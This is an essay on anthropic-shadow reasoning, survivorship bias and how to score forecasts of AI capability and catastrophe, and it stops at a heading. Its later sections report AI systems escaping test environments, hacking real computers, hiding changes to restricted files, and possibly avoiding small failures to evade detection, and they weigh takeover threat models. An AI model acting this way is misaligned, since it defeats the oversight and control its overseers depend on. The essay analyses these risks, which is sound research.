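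In *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blogger responds to Ryan Briggs's observation that predictions of gods ending the world have always failed. The blogger replies that people can find out that a prophet was wrong only if they survive, so for all anyone knows, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job". If so, the failed prophecies of extinction on sceptics' lists are worthless as evidence, because every surviving society would have such a list, however dangerous its history had been. This problem is worse than the hindsight bias in lists of foolish panics, because someone compiling those lists could have included a warning that proved right, such as the one about leaded petrol, but nobody would survive an extinction to include it.

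The objection applies fully only to disasters that leave nobody alive, because only those are sure to be missing from the historical record. Famines and world wars leave survivors who can record them. If a nuclear war had killed hundreds of millions of people in the 1960s, the survivors would know about it.

### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) coined that term for the catastrophes missing from our record of the past because they would have left no one to observe them. They argued that this gap makes people underestimate the most destructive risks, and they offered a simple model of how large the error might be.

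Their example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 0.5 chance of occurring in any million-year period, and humanity has only a 0.1 chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 would have no eruption in one period. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with people, of which 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past.

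In general, if p is the chance of the event and q is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving histories that contain the event is

pq / (1 − p + pq) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

Suppose an eruption has a one in two chance of happening, and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving it. The true chance of an eruption is then 5.5 times as high as the frequency that survivors find on average. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

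Ćirković and colleagues were thinking mainly of natural hazards whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. Geologists could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that had struck in the last million years, because the impact would have left no one alive to find it. Astronomers can reduce this bias by counting asteroids in the sky, including ones that would kill everyone if they hit. Ćirković and colleagues also criticised the collider's safety report for relying partly on the age of the solar system. Their criticism doesn't apply to the evidence from white dwarfs, since people would still be here if a black hole had swallowed one of those stars.

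Tegmark and Bostrom raised the same worry about colliders in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). They wrote that the Earth's long survival gives "a false sense of security", because observers always live in places that have escaped destruction. Some cosmic disaster could typically sterilise a region of space every 10,000 years, and the Earth may have been extremely lucky.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided relying on our survival by looking at when the Earth formed. If disasters that end all life on a planet were frequent, almost all civilisations would arise on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late. They concluded that these disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

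### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He doesn't dispute the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5, which starts with a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors will find in the ground. But he thinks this is the wrong calculation for estimating risk, because real survivors know what is in the ground and want to work out the chance of eruption.

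Thomas claims that long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare, but that once we take survival as given, the observed frequency of these events is evidence of a higher true rate. Thomas concludes that the two effects cancel, so the true rate is probably close to the observed one.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose a geologist thinks the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in 11. As before, humanity survives an eruption one time in ten. The rock record covers 11 periods and shows one eruption.

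| Evidence | Its probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Its probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | The lower chance, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 9.9% | The higher chance, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | The lower chance, by 72 to 1 |

A geologist who used only the middle row would conclude that eruptions were common and that people had been lucky. But if eruptions had a one-in-two chance in each period, humanity would survive 11 periods only about once in 700 attempts. Thomas calls ignoring how unlikely that is a form of base-rate neglect, like trusting a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

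The last row has nothing to do with death. If a coin lands heads once in 11 tosses, that also favours a one-in-11 chance of heads over a one-in-two chance by 72 to 1. The algebra explains why. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ.

The final factor, qᵏ, does not contain p, so it doesn't affect the relative likelihood of different values of p. The rest is the ordinary formula for the probability of k heads in n tosses. Ćirković and colleagues use the same expression in their model of a series of disasters, but they don't draw Thomas's conclusion from it.

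Thomas also illustrates the point with an example in which Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how biased it is. His dog Gemma sometimes barks when she sees heads, but this time she stays quiet throughout. Her silence suggests that there were few heads, but once Jacob has counted them, he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence. Likewise, our survival is informative only to someone who has not examined the record of eruptions.

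Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that Jacob would still have been there if the dog had barked. Thomas therefore compares two observers who know the same facts about eruptions. Jack lives on Earth and would not exist if an eruption had killed his ancestors. Jill studies the Earth from Mars, where no such danger exists. She could have found a dead planet, so the Earth's survival is ordinary evidence for her that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas sees no reason why Jack should reach a different conclusion just because he could not have seen the alternative.

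He grants that people will usually underestimate the chance of an event if their record contains none, since the observed frequency is zero and the true one can't be lower. But the same is true of a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, so the underestimate doesn't depend on the event being deadly.

### When survivors really do mislead

Thomas accepts that survivorship bias exists and illustrates it with an imagined researcher, David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence for the diet, because David chose people who had already lived to 100 and could probably have found ten even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people at random and all had lived to 100, the result would be impressive.

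The answer depends on whether survival played a part in choosing the cases. In David's study it did, because he looked for old people. The shadow seems convincing if we imagine someone searching the universe for an inhabited planet and then choosing ours. Thomas argues that no such search took place, and that our being here is part of the evidence.

An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, uses Russian roulette to test whether survival is evidence of safety. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and must play again. A player who always keeps the first gun survives both rounds about half the time, while a player who always switches survives about once in 1,000 games, because switching guarantees one shot with the dangerous gun. Someone who thinks survivors learn nothing from surviving would have no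 reason to prefer keeping the gun, which makes that view hard to maintain.

Two papers on broader questions also argue against explaining evidence away on the grounds that we had to exist to observe it. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that nobody could observe a lifeless world, but denies that this explains why there is life. *Antropocentric Bias* argues that anthropic reasoning wrongly treats a general problem about evidence as one specific to observers.

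### The disputed assumption

Thomas expects controversy over an assumption about self-locating evidence, which is information about who or where one is rather than what the world is like. Suppose Jacob has forgotten who he is and knows only that the world contains either 10 people or 100. If he learns that he is Jacob, he should lean towards the smaller world, because he had a one-in-10 chance of being Jacob there and a one-in-100 chance in the larger one.

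This matters because fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live. Suppose someone who doesn't know who she is sets her confidence in an eruption equal to its known chance. Learning her identity would then make worlds with fewer people seem more likely to her, which would raise her confidence in an eruption above the known chance. Her confidence can therefore match the known chance before she learns who she is or afterwards, but not both.

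Thomas thinks she should match it afterwards, since people are normally in that situation. He says to "let the chips fall where they may" in the strange case of someone who has no idea who, where or when she is. His main reason is that ordinary reasoning about coins should not depend on how many people will exist as a result of the toss. This assumption seems sensible, but philosophers who want one theory to cover both situations may reject it.

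Rejecting it would not obviously restore the shadow. The number of people who ever live is the same whether Jack or Jill does the calculation, so any correction should affect both. That correction would be more like the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity's future is probably short because people would otherwise be unlikely to find themselves so near the beginning.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed rebuttal as of late 2026, but when Rose (2024) shared the paper on an online forum, commenters worked through small cases using the two main rival theories of self-locating evidence. In one case, the annual risk is equally likely to be one in two or one in 10, and people live through the first year of a world that lasts at most two years. Under both theories, surviving that year lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50 percent to about 36 percent, as ordinary evidence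 would. If there are two inhabited planets instead of one, the probability falls only to about 39 percent under one of the theories. Survival is still evidence of safety under either theory.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that the full effect holds only if there are a very large number of inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. The first condition may well be true, but the second is hard even to define, because nobody knows whether to count from the planet's formation, the origin of life or the invention of language. Bostrom himself has argued that a respectable anthropic conclusion should not depend heavily on such a choice. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), which is about life on other planets, still treats the choice of population as the central difficulty.

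Even people who accept the shadow may not think it changes much. *A Pin and a Balloon* estimates that in most plausible cases, the shadow shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. More worryingly, the abstract suggests that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. If Thomas is right, our survival is no reason to think any catastrophe is overdue.

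His argument also supports part of the sceptics' case. If each of ten past prophecies of extinction had had an even chance of coming true, humanity would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all. We can therefore be fairly sure that the people who made them were not good at judging the danger. But this is evidence about the dangers they warned of, which did not include AI.

### Risks that nobody has faced

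Bias is a different problem from lack of exposure. If Thomas is right, a man who has lived beside a river for 80 years has good evidence about its floods, even if a large one would have drowned him. But those years give him no such evidence about the volcano on the island where he plans to retire.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) shows that surviving a long exposure to a risk can be strong evidence that the risk is low. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards cause extinction at a constant annual rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of one in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At a rate of one in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too.

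Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then checked whether the anthropic shadow could bias this result. People needed time to develop language, writing and science before they could study their own past, so perhaps only a lucky species would do the calculation. The researchers found that this could badly distort the limits only if it were almost impossible for scientific observers to appear early. Otherwise, a species in a very dangerous world would usually die out or develop science quickly, so it would rarely look back on a long, safe past. Thomas thinks even this check was unnecessary, because our long survival is evidence that the rate is low. He makes the same complaint about Tegmark and Bostrom, whose method excluded average gaps between disasters shorter than 2.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence. He calculates that they could have excluded gaps shorter than 4.5 billion years by treating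 our survival directly as evidence.

The two sides disagree about how far to trust the record of natural risks, but they agree on which risks it covers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that they can give no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise exclude disasters that become possible only with new technology. *Extinction of the human species* predicts that further breakthroughs will make possible weapons even more devastating than nuclear bombs. When each such weapon first appeared, there would be no record of people surviving alongside it, however long they had survived before.

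### Eighty years without nuclear war

Nuclear weapons are an intermediate case, because people have lived with them for decades but not for millennia. If the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, say r, then the chance of n years without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

We set this equal to 5 percent and solve for r to find the largest annual risk consistent with the record at 95 percent confidence. For the about 80 years since 1945, the answer is roughly 3.7 percent. Any higher risk would have produced a record this peaceful less than one time in 20. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If something has not happened in n trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/n, which here gives 3.75 percent.

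The actual risk may be far below this limit, but the limit is not very reassuring. A risk of 3.7 percent a year would mean a 31 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade. A risk of 1 percent a year would have left about a 45 percent chance of 80 years without nuclear war, so the record is hardly any evidence against a risk that high.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. The peaceful outcome doesn't show that he was wrong, because even at the higher figure, war would be avoided half the time. A record of 80 years may therefore contain a few very dangerous weeks and many fairly safe years, and its average would be a poor guide to the next crisis.

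The anthropic shadow makes little difference here, and the short record is a much bigger problem. Suppose a nuclear war would leave people alive to study history nine times out of ten. Even by Ćirković and colleagues' formula, the true risk would then be at most about 11 percent higher than the frequency survivors would find on average, so a risk of 3.7 percent would look like about 3.3 percent.

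As far as anyone knows, people have never lived alongside an AI system able to overpower humanity, so the corresponding record for AI has not begun. With n equal to zero, (1 − r)ⁿ equals 1 whatever the risk r is, so the record cannot rule out any level of risk. The table shows how slowly safe years lower the upper limit on the risk.

| Years of exposure without a catastrophe | Highest annual risk not excluded at 95% confidence |
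|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% |

Our survival so far puts no upper limit on the risk from AI, but this is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Nobody had lived with a passenger railway before the first one opened, yet it would have been foolish to conclude that it would probably destroy civilisation, because engineers knew what a locomotive could and could not do. Similarly, someone who thinks that AI is safe can point to how the systems work or to how people will control them. Our survival through the 80 years since Hiroshima and the 200,000 years before it doesn't support either argument.

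### Do years with weaker AI count?

Sceptics can reply that we have had some exposure to the risk. People have lived with steadily more capable AI systems for years without a catastrophe. If advanced AI had a strong tendency to turn on people, weaker versions should already have shown signs of it. On this view, each year with a stronger system is a partial test of the more advanced system that people fear.

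Partial exposure to a danger can be good evidence when someone knows how it relates to the full danger. For example, Tegmark and Bostrom cite an earlier safety report, according to which nature causes potentially dangerous particle collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. They therefore convert a limit of one natural disaster in a billion years into a limit of one accelerator disaster in a trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reason similarly about diseases, which modern travel could make more dangerous than they were for our ancestors. Even using the most cautious limit on the old risk, someone who claims that a natural disease has more than a one-in-1,000 chance per year of killing everyone would have to believe that modern conditions have multiplied that risk at least 14 times.

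Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. A present system might pose a tenth of the danger of a system able to overpower humanity, or a millionth, or none. Even the generous assumption that all four years since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 count as full exposure would exclude only annual risks above 53 percent. If each year counted as half a year of exposure, the limit would be 78 percent.

Our survival so far is weak evidence of safety even if danger rises smoothly with capability, which is the assumption most favourable to the sceptics. Suppose the annual risk was 1, 2, 4 and 8 percent over the past four years and will be 16 percent in the next. The chance of getting through those first four years without a catastrophe would be about 86 percent. With no risk it would be 100 percent, so four quiet years are only very slight evidence against the rising danger. If the danger instead appears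 suddenly, once a system can defeat every human defence, the quiet years before that point are no evidence about the risk beyond it.

Sceptics have a stronger argument if they look at smaller failures as well as the absence of a catastrophe. If serious but survivable failures were 100 times as frequent as catastrophes, we would expect about 15 of them in the same four years, and seeing none would be strong evidence against the rising risk. The weak point is the figure of 100, which would have to come from a theory of how small failures relate to large ones. The figure would also be wrong if a capable system avoided small failures to escape detection.

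Models' behaviour can be informative even when they are too weak to do much harm. A takeover requires a system to attempt one and to succeed. Today's systems would almost certainly fail, so the absence of a takeover is weak evidence about whether they would ever try, and their behaviour in tests is better evidence. The attacks on real computers by Anthropic's models in 2026 were evidence of how models act when they have the chance. The models did not hide the attacks, and this evidence favoured the sceptics.

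The most useful partial exposure would come from systems that could do serious damage and had plenty of opportunity. An AI that controlled a large company's payments for ten years and never stole would be better evidence of safety than one that had only written poems. But more informative trials are also more dangerous, and full exposure would mean living with systems that could overpower everyone. Even then, we would have to survive for about 300 years to rule out an annual risk of 1 percent on that evidence alone.

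## Does a record on predicted harms apply to predicted capabilities?

Some Victorian doctors warned that the jolting of trains could drive passengers insane. They were wrong about the effect on the brain, but nobody disputed that trains could go fast, because people could see that they did. Most entries on the sceptics' lists are harm warnings like this one, claims that a given kind of damage will result. A capability warning is the narrower claim that a system will be able to do something dangerous.

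People who worried about advanced AI twenty years ago had to argue both that such machines could be built and that they could cause harm, because the machines did not yet exist. Many critics never considered the harm because they thought the machines were a fantasy. Forecasters can now begin to score that objection separately from the predictions of harm.

### From capability to catastrophe

An AI catastrophe would take four steps. A system becomes able to cause one. It tries to, or somebody uses it to. The defences fail. The damage then spreads across the world instead of stopping at one company or country. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the four steps, with each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

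P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(attempt | able) × P(defences fail | attempt) × P(global damage | defences fail)

The table gives invented estimates for three people.

| Person | Able | Attempt | Defences fail | Global damage | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, once the capability exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Sceptic about capability | 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.125% | 12.5% |
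| Sceptic about harm | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.08% | 0.1% |

At first, both sceptics put the risk at about one in 1,000. When the capability arrives, the sceptic who doubted it would has to raise the estimate a hundredfold, while the sceptic who doubted it would cause harm hardly changes theirs.

The worried forecaster could be repeatedly right about the first step and still be badly wrong about the outcome. Suppose she applies the same percentages to 100 smaller dangers, none of which could kill everyone. She expects 80 of the capabilities to arrive and ten disasters to follow. Eighty do arrive, but if the sceptic about harm is right about the later steps, the expected number of disasters is only 0.08, so there will probably be none. She has then predicted the number of new capabilities correctly and overestimated the expected number of disasters by a factor of 125. Anyone who counted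 only disasters would call all 100 of her warnings false alarms, including the 80 that were right about the capability.

The steps are less separate than they look in the table. A system that is better at attacking computers may also be better at evading the people who guard them, but defenders can use the same system to repair their software before it is attacked. A new capability can therefore raise or lower the estimates for the later steps.

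### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and fraudulent emails. It withheld the full model, called the decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right.

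OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The version it published in February was 8 percent of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out nine months after the announcement. Outside researchers used the time to study how people might misuse the model.

Some findings about GPT-2 were worrying. In a Cornell study cited in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72 percent of one group of readers judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had helped select the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 that produced propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

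Detection was also unreliable. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, then on a website where 100 of 10,000 posts were synthetic, it would catch 95 of those and wrongly flag 495 posts by people.

Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam but had found no sign of anyone doing it, although the model could write convincing text and the defences against it were weak.

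Jack Clark, who had helped write the original announcement, looked back on it five years later in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He writes that everything on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later. The effects also seemed less significant than he and his colleagues had expected. They had not listed the most disruptive use, which was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money.

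Clark thinks he and his colleagues went wrong partly by asking what an evil OpenAI would do with the model, when few organisations had OpenAI's skills and money. Abuse became common only once ordinary people could use the technology through simple websites. He also regrets that they did not test more of their fears. They had a study comparing synthetic news with real news, but no experiment to support the warning about impersonation.

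OpenAI's announcement looks like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. The staged release probably doesn't explain why so little happened, because more than five other groups had told OpenAI by August 2019 that they had replicated the model, and the abuse still came mostly with later systems. Clark even suspects that withholding the model encouraged people to copy it. But the announcement was right about what language models would make possible. OpenAI had written about both, so a scorer could count the warning as right or wrong.

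Clark concludes that people who understand a technology can often foresee its uses, but have a poor record of predicting when those uses will arrive, on what scale, and how severe the effects will be. The case gives sceptics a fair point, because the exaggerated warning was about harm from AI rather than from an older technology such as trains. But Clark was writing in 2024, and his judgement that the harms were modest applies only to the models available by then.

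### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers a better test of capability forecasts, because participants gave probabilities before anyone knew the outcomes. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI progress that occurred.

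| Milestone | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

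Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Each question alone favours the experts' estimates over the superforecasters' by between two and four to one. Together the four would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent, but the same advances in language models produced all four surprises, so the combined evidence may not be much stronger than the evidence from one question.

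The experts' advantage may also have come from optimism about technology in general. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts' forecasts were further off. For example, the experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple assumption that nothing would change.

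The most important result for the argument from false alarms is that participants' accuracy on the resolved short-range questions had almost no correlation with their long-range estimates of existential risk. Their accuracy therefore gave no good reason to trust people who thought catastrophe likely more or less than people who thought it unlikely.

### Capabilities and effects in 2025

A later survey asked 421 people to predict how AI would develop during 2025. Most had some experience in the field, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines better than people at every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, found that the respondents' median forecasts for technical tests were mostly close to the actual scores. They expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very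 hard mathematics problems, and the best model reached 40.7 percent. They expected 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and the result was 80.9 percent. They missed by the most on hacking problems, where they expected 62 percent and models reached 82 percent.

They did worse on AI's effects on the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

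Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. The median estimate was 30 percent, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many forecasters had doubted that models could meaningfully help someone with only basic training make such a weapon. The high rating is still a finding about capability, because it describes what a person could do with the model rather than what anyone has done.

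### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a forecast with an ending in which AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, is easier to check than most warnings because it gives dates for many earlier events. In April 2026, an independent tracker counted 27 of its 53 predictions (51 percent) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. That figure could overstate the forecast's accuracy, since ten of the 27 were only on track and might still fail. It could also understate it, since only four of the other 26 were behind schedule, while the rest were too early to test or had only begun to show signs of coming true.

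The tracker's creator noticed that most capability predictions were running late, while several about security and government had come true early, and described this as risks arriving before capabilities. The main example was an AI model's skill at finding flaws in software, but that skill is itself a capability. The harm would come if somebody used those flaws to attack a hospital or a power grid.

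The forecasters have also assessed their own predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year's predicted progress took about 18 months. Other ways of averaging gave 58 to 84 percent. The forecasters judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. The forecasters had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for test scores in mid-2025, so part of the improvement may come from the change of method. They also acknowledged a missed prediction about China. The scenario had the government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but as far as the forecasters knew, this had not happened.

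Their expectations about timing have moved back and forth. One milestone is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for this milestone later. He then moved it earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

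All these scores concern the early part of the story, before its AI systems are strong enough to take over. Even with a perfect score on that part, we would not know whether systems that strong would try to take over, or whether people could stop them.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports a smaller test with clearer probabilities. In January the blogger gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 percent chance of managing each of five harder ones. If those estimates were sound, AI should manage about five of the ten. By 13 August it had clearly managed two: playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple interactive story game.

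Whether AI had completed a fourth task, producing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, depended on what one counted. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but critics doubted that they could explain the results well enough to write the paper unaided. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. The blogger concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than expected, but warned that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

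### Missed deadlines

Public figures have made much bolder predictions, and many have failed. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger jessicata graded a collection of forecasts about that year. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which jessicata marks as mostly false. Another forecaster expected a new AI agent to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

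Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said early in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. jessicata marks this prediction as false for September 2025, although a commenter replied that the verdict depends on whether one counts lines of code or useful work. Even if the prediction was false, missing the deadline doesn't mean the capability will never arrive.

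People who warn of danger have also gotten their dates wrong. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked on the GPT-2 announcement with Amodei and Clark, wrote in 2025 that AI seemed likely to become capable that year of causing a very serious incident, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. jessicata marks this as likely false, for lack of any strong sign that it had come true. But Brundage's forecast was about what AI could do, so the absence of a disaster could not refute it without evidence about the models themselves.

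Sceptics have been right about some AI capabilities and wrong about others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025. But jessicata wrongly expected models to keep failing at a certain kind of word puzzle.

Most of the errors in jessicata's collection came from expecting too much of AI, whereas both groups in the 2022 tournament expected too little. The difference is probably largely due to who made the forecasts. As jessicata points out, people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. Every tournament participant was asked the same questions, so the results are better evidence of what informed people expected.

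Other warnings are too vague or too distant to score. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, predicted AI smarter than people within five to 20 years, a period that doesn't end until 2043. Critics also sometimes treat a proposed safety rule as a failed prediction, although people can propose a precaution without predicting harm. In 2023, for example, a non-profit called The Future Society recommended strict audits for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, saying they might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Companies released models above that threshold without a catastrophe, which suggests that the threshold was too low.

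### Conceding the technology but not the danger

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He was alarmed to find them talking mostly about AI. He wrote in Vox that a movement able to help the world's poorest people might be wasting its effort on speculation about a technology that did not exist.

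In 2026 Matthews wrote that it was now "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already have been preparing for it. He had also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He now thinks those groups were worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had supposed.

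He concedes the importance of the technology and how quickly it would improve. He does not say that he should have accepted anyone's estimate of the danger, and he points out that the people he met in 2015 disagreed about it then and still do. He still doubts predictions of 30 percent annual economic growth and robot factories in the desert. But he says he trusts this community much more than he used to, including when its members make predictions that sound wild.

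That greater trust is reasonable for predictions about what AI will be able to do, since the community did well on those. It is less clearly justified for predictions of catastrophe. Matthews is also only one person, and he now works for a foundation that funds AI safety research. Someone who dismissed a warning in 2015 and still thinks they were right has less reason to write about it. Matthews's essay is good evidence that an intelligent critic can be wrong about a capability for respectable reasons, but we can't infer from it how often this happens.

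Luke Muehlhauser (2026) tried to assess the early warnings more directly after AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked another company. He asked Anthropic's model Claude to judge how well four documents from before 2015 had held up. According to Muehlhauser's summary, Claude judged an essay by Yudkowsky and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to be largely right about "the shape of the problem" but largely wrong about what form the technology would take. The third document was a 2008 paper in which Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would develop some of the same drives, such as protecting themselves. Researchers have since observed some of these drives, according to the summary, though not in the kind of system Omohundro expected.

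If this is right, the early writers misjudged how people would build AI, an area where OpenAI did well in 2019, but partly foresaw how AI would behave. Their partial success would be evidence about the second step of a catastrophe, on which benchmark scores have little bearing.

However, the review is weak evidence. Muehlhauser did not check Claude's assessments, and he chose the documents himself. The fourth document was a 2013 conversation that included him and Amodei, whose company makes Claude. "The shape of the problem" is also vague enough that a generous reader could match it to many outcomes. In a fairer test, independent judges would list each specific claim before looking at the outcomes.

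### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. The case shows that much can remain uncertain at each step even when a dangerous capability seems to have arrived.

According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the model found thousands of serious software flaws that nobody had known about, in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. The skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, as *AI 2027* had predicted a year earlier.

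Finding a software flaw is a different skill from exploiting it, which means writing a program that uses the flaw to take control of a computer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The count of thousands of flaws does not establish such a gain, because older tools or weaker models might have found many of the same ones. A forecaster who predicted "a leap in hacking ability" was therefore clearly right about exploiting flaws, but perhaps not about finding them.

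The evidence on the second step is mixed. In one test, the model combined four flaws to escape from a restricted environment, got onto the internet and emailed a researcher, but the researchers had told it to try to escape. More worryingly, in another test it hid changes it had made to restricted files, apparently without being asked. The later cases in which Anthropic's models attacked real computers are better evidence of what models do when nobody has told them to break out.

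Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected competitors to develop similar capabilities within six to 18 months, so the defenders' head start may not be long. If no disaster follows, it will be hard to say whether the danger was small or the repairs came in time.

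FutureSearch, whose forecasters were the most cautious of those who contributed to the timeline estimates behind *AI 2027*, found the resemblance to the scenario unnerving. But some of its comparisons are loose. In the scenario, the government sidelines people sympathetic to AI safety inside the leading company. FutureSearch compares this to the US government's attempt in 2026 to exclude the whole of Anthropic from federal contracts. People who look for parallels after the event usually find a few. After making these comparisons, FutureSearch's forecaster moved the expected date for superhuman programmers only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

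### Two inferences from the forecasting record

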